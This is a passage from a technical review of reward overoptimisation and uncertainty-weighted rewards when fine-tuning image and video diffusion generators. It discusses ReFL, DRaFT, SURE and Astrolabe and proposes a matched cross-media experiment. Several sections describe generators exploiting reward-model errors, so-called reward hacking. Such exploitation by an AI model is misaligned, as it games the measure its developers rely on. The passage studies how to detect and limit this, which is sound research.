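DRaFT, a related method, sends the gradient back through all the denoising steps or only the last few. In both cases the update uses the chain rule,

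$$\nabla_\theta r(x_0) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0}r(x_0).$$

A language model outputs discrete words, so a gradient can't pass through them without an approximation. Text fine-tuning therefore normally uses only the reward model's scores.

Access to the gradient makes small errors in an image reward much easier to exploit. Suppose we raise or lower each of an image's $d$ pixel values by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. The reward typically changes by about $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla r\rVert_2$ if the signs of these changes are random, and rises by about $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla r\rVert_1$ if they match the gradient's. When all the gradient's entries are about the same size, the second change is about $\sqrt d$ times as large, or about 890 times for a 512-pixel square colour image. The generator can't control every pixel independently, so its real advantage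 is smaller.

Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because they follow the reward model's gradient. In one example from Kim and Sim, a version of DRaFT raised the HPSv2.1 score while other scores and visual quality got worse. The example doesn't compare DRaFT with a policy-gradient method, so it doesn't show whether following the gradient made the hacking worse.

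Gradient training also affects how a developer should use an uncertainty estimate $u$. With a penalty, the generator follows

$$\nabla r-\lambda\nabla u,$$

so it also learns which changes make $u$ smaller. Some of these may be invisible changes that bring ensemble members into agreement without improving the image. A penalty that works with GRPO could therefore fail with ReFL. A developer can avoid this by treating the uncertainty as a fixed weight $w$, so that the generator follows $w\nabla r$. It then gets no direct information about how to lower the uncertainty, but the weight can't correct a gradient that points in the wrong direction.

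ReFL needs more memory for video, because it has to decode every frame into pixels and store what it needs for backpropagation. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids decoding by scoring the latent, the compressed form in which the generator works. Its reward model uses the first eight blocks of a video generator and can score a video at any stage of denoising. It judged motion quality correctly 85.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for VideoAlign, and training was at least 1.4 times as fast as ReFL on pixels. The method alternates reward updates with ordinary training on selected videos to limit overoptimisation, but it doesn't estimate uncertainty.

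### One weighting rule for images and video

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training*, add such an estimate and use the same rule for both visual media. Their method, SURE, builds on the latent reward model from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), which assigns the same uncertainty to all images at the same noise level. SURE also predicts an extra variance $v_{\mathrm{res}}$ for each latent, so the total is

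$$V = 2\sigma^2+\sigma_0^2+v_{\mathrm{res}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, from 0 to 1, and $\sigma_0^2$ is a small constant.

The reward model learns the extra variance from ordinary comparisons. Training lowers the variance of both outputs when the model ranks a pair correctly and raises it when the model ranks them wrongly. The variance therefore reflects how hard similar comparisons were to predict. As with the mean-and-variance heads for text, it may be too small on unfamiliar outputs.

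During fine-tuning, SURE defines reliability as $\rho = 1/\sqrt V$ and compares it with the average $\bar\rho$ over samples at the same denoising step. Each sample's reward gets the weight

$$\beta = \beta_{\mathrm{base}}+\lambda\min\!\big(\max(\rho/\bar\rho-1,\,0),\,B\big),$$

where $B$ caps the bonus for reliable samples. The method stops gradients through the weight, so the generator can't learn to lower the variance directly.

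Suppose two samples have extra variances of 0.1 and 0.5, and $\beta_{\mathrm{base}}$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. If we ignore $\sigma_0^2$ and the cap, the more reliable sample gets a weight of 1.28 at a noise level of 0.2 but only 1.06 at 0.8, while the other gets 1 at both levels. SURE therefore distinguishes least between samples early in denoising, when the noise term dominates.

SURE's assumption that noise makes rewards less certain may suit images better than motion. In experiments by Mi and colleagues, the video reward model was most accurate at a noise level of 0.8, where SURE assumes 16 times as much noise-related variance as at 0.2. The video generator settles much of the motion early, so a very noisy latent may already contain enough information to judge it. If so, the same noise level implies different amounts of uncertainty in images and video.

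SURE's reward model predicted image preferences somewhat more accurately than the earlier latent model. When both used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its average accuracy over four benchmarks was 73.5%, compared with 71.5% for the earlier model. With FLUX, the figures were 72.2% and 69.9%. HPSv3, which works on pixels, reached 74.8%.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned three image generators and the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, a video generator. They report more stable training, less reward hacking and the highest VBench quality, semantic and total scores among the video methods they compared. The other methods include DanceGRPO and the one from Mi and colleagues, which use different reward models and training procedures, so the scores show that the whole system works well but don't isolate the effect of the variance. Measuring that effect would require a comparison run with the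 same reward model and equal weights.

### Can a selective penalty work for video?

The GARDO paper left video as an open question because its method needs extra reward models. *Astrolabe* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) adapted GARDO's selective KL penalty to fast video generators that produce a video clip by clip. Its reward combines HPSv3 scores for the best 30% of frames, VideoAlign's motion score on greyscale video, and VideoAlign's score for matching the text. The KL penalty applies only to clips that rank much higher on the main reward than on the others.

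The table shows what happened to one generator under different rewards. VBench played no part in the reward.

| Training reward | HPSv3 | Motion | Match with text | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.48 | 1.69 | −0.015 | 84.04 |
| Visual quality | 10.92 | 1.58 | −0.075 | 83.21 |
| Visual quality and motion | 10.67 | 1.74 | −0.068 | 83.95 |
| All three | 10.84 | 1.80 | 0.065 | 84.46 |

Training on visual quality alone produced nearly static clips and lowered the VBench score. Using all three rewards prevented this, which supports combining scorers with different purposes.

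The evidence for the selective penalty is much weaker. The next table compares KL penalties on the same generator.

| KL penalty | HPSv3 | Motion | Match with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.67 | 1.74 | −0.068 |
| Weak, on every clip | 10.52 | 1.71 | 0.012 |
| Strong, on every clip | 10.28 | 1.68 | 0.028 |
| Selective, with a moving reference | 10.84 | 1.80 | 0.065 |

The figures without a penalty are identical to those in the previous table for training on visual quality and motion. If they come from the same run, that run also lacked the text reward, which would explain why its clips matched the text poorly. All three columns report rewards used in training, so penalising only a minority of clips should raise these scores more than penalising every clip, whether or not it prevents reward hacking.

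Running several scorers on video takes a lot of compute. Each training epoch in *Astrolabe* generates 24 clips for each of 48 prompts, or 1,152 clips. If HPSv3, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 16 frames per clip, it would evaluate 18,432 images per epoch. An ensemble of five such models would need 92,160 evaluations. Several small heads on one latent reward model would need far less compute, but they would all miss anything its features don't capture. They might miss brief movements, since Li and colleagues note in their survey of video fine-tuning that compression into latents makes fine temporal detail harder to access.

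### Which methods have researchers tested in each medium?

The table covers experiments that optimised outputs using an uncertainty estimate or trust weight. "Held-out" means the evidence includes human judgements, a gold reward or another measure that neither the training reward nor the uncertainty estimate used. "Related" means the only evidence comes from the training rewards or the model that supplied the uncertainty. "Untested" means no published test appears to exist.

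| Method | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty on a purpose-trained reward model | Held-out | Held-out | Untested |
| Contrasting prompts and two public scorers (TextNorm) | Untested | Held-out | Untested |
| Bayesian non-negative reward model | Held-out | Untested | Untested |
| Penalty based on predicted quantiles | Related | Untested | Untested |
| Weights from prediction intervals (UARM) | Untested | Untested | Untested |
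| Weights from the stability of an advantage's sign (SignCert-PO) | Held-out | Untested | Untested |
| Weights on whole prompts (BPGO) | Untested | Held-out | Held-out |
| Weights from predicted variance (SURE) | Untested | Held-out | Held-out |
| KL penalty scaled by ensemble variance | Held-out | Untested | Untested |
| KL penalty on suspect outputs (GARDO, *Astrolabe*) | Untested | Held-out | Related |

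Only uncertainty penalties on purpose-trained reward models have evidence from held-out tests in both text and images, though the text and image experiments used different estimators and training methods. A held-out test doesn't always show that a method worked, and BPGO's video results, for example, may be mostly due to chance.

### A matched experiment

Researchers would need to run a method in different media, changing as little else as possible, to find out whether it transfers. The text part could follow *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, which relabelled 30,000 examples with a gold model and used the same proxy and the same gold model for every algorithm. The image and video parts would need gold models too, preferably with backbones different from those of the proxies.

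In each medium, researchers would train five reward models on resampled comparisons. They should adjust the amount of data until the reward models are about equally accurate in all media, say 70% on new pairs. Otherwise, images could look easier to protect from overoptimisation just because their reward models were better trained.

They would also build a mixed ensemble for each medium, with scorers that measure different things, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and brevity for text, or beauty, correct objects and legible writing for images. If disagreement predicts errors well in the retrained ensembles but poorly in the mixed ones, even for text, the choice of scorers would explain the failure better than the medium does.

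Before optimisation, the researchers would put the proxy and gold scores on a common scale and check how well $u$ predicts the gap between them. They would do this within each prompt, separately for ordinary outputs and the highest-scoring ones. If a method's $u$ fails this check in one medium, it no longer measures reward uncertainty there, even if the method improves training.

They would then compare four rewards: a single model's score, the ensemble's mean, the mean minus a variance penalty, and the mean minus a shuffled penalty. Shuffling randomly reassigns the penalties among the outputs for each prompt, which preserves their overall size but not their match to particular outputs. If the shuffled penalty works as well as the real one, the benefit comes from weaker or noisier optimisation rather than from penalising the outputs with the most uncertain rewards.

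The experiments should start with best-of-n sampling, because the same KL formula applies to text, images and video. With 1,000 outputs for each of 200 prompts, text and images would reach a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Video could be limited to 64 clips per prompt, which would reach 3.2 nats and require 12,800 clips in total. GRPO would follow, with at least five runs per condition, because differences between runs can be as large as the effects being measured. For images, the researchers would also test ReFL with the same rewards. If the penalty helped under GRPO but not under ReFL, the likely reason would be ReFL's access to the reward model's gradients.

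The main result would be the gold score plotted against the proxy score over each full run. Human raters should also compare outputs from the variance-penalised and mean-reward runs at equal proxy scores, since a gold model may share the proxies' errors. With 1,000 independent comparisons per medium, the margin of error on a win rate would be about three percentage points. The method would transfer if the real penalty beat both the plain mean and the shuffled penalty in every medium. If it did so only for text, but $u$ still predicted errors for images, researchers should examine how visual training uses the estimate. If $u$ did not predict errors for images, they would need a different estimator.
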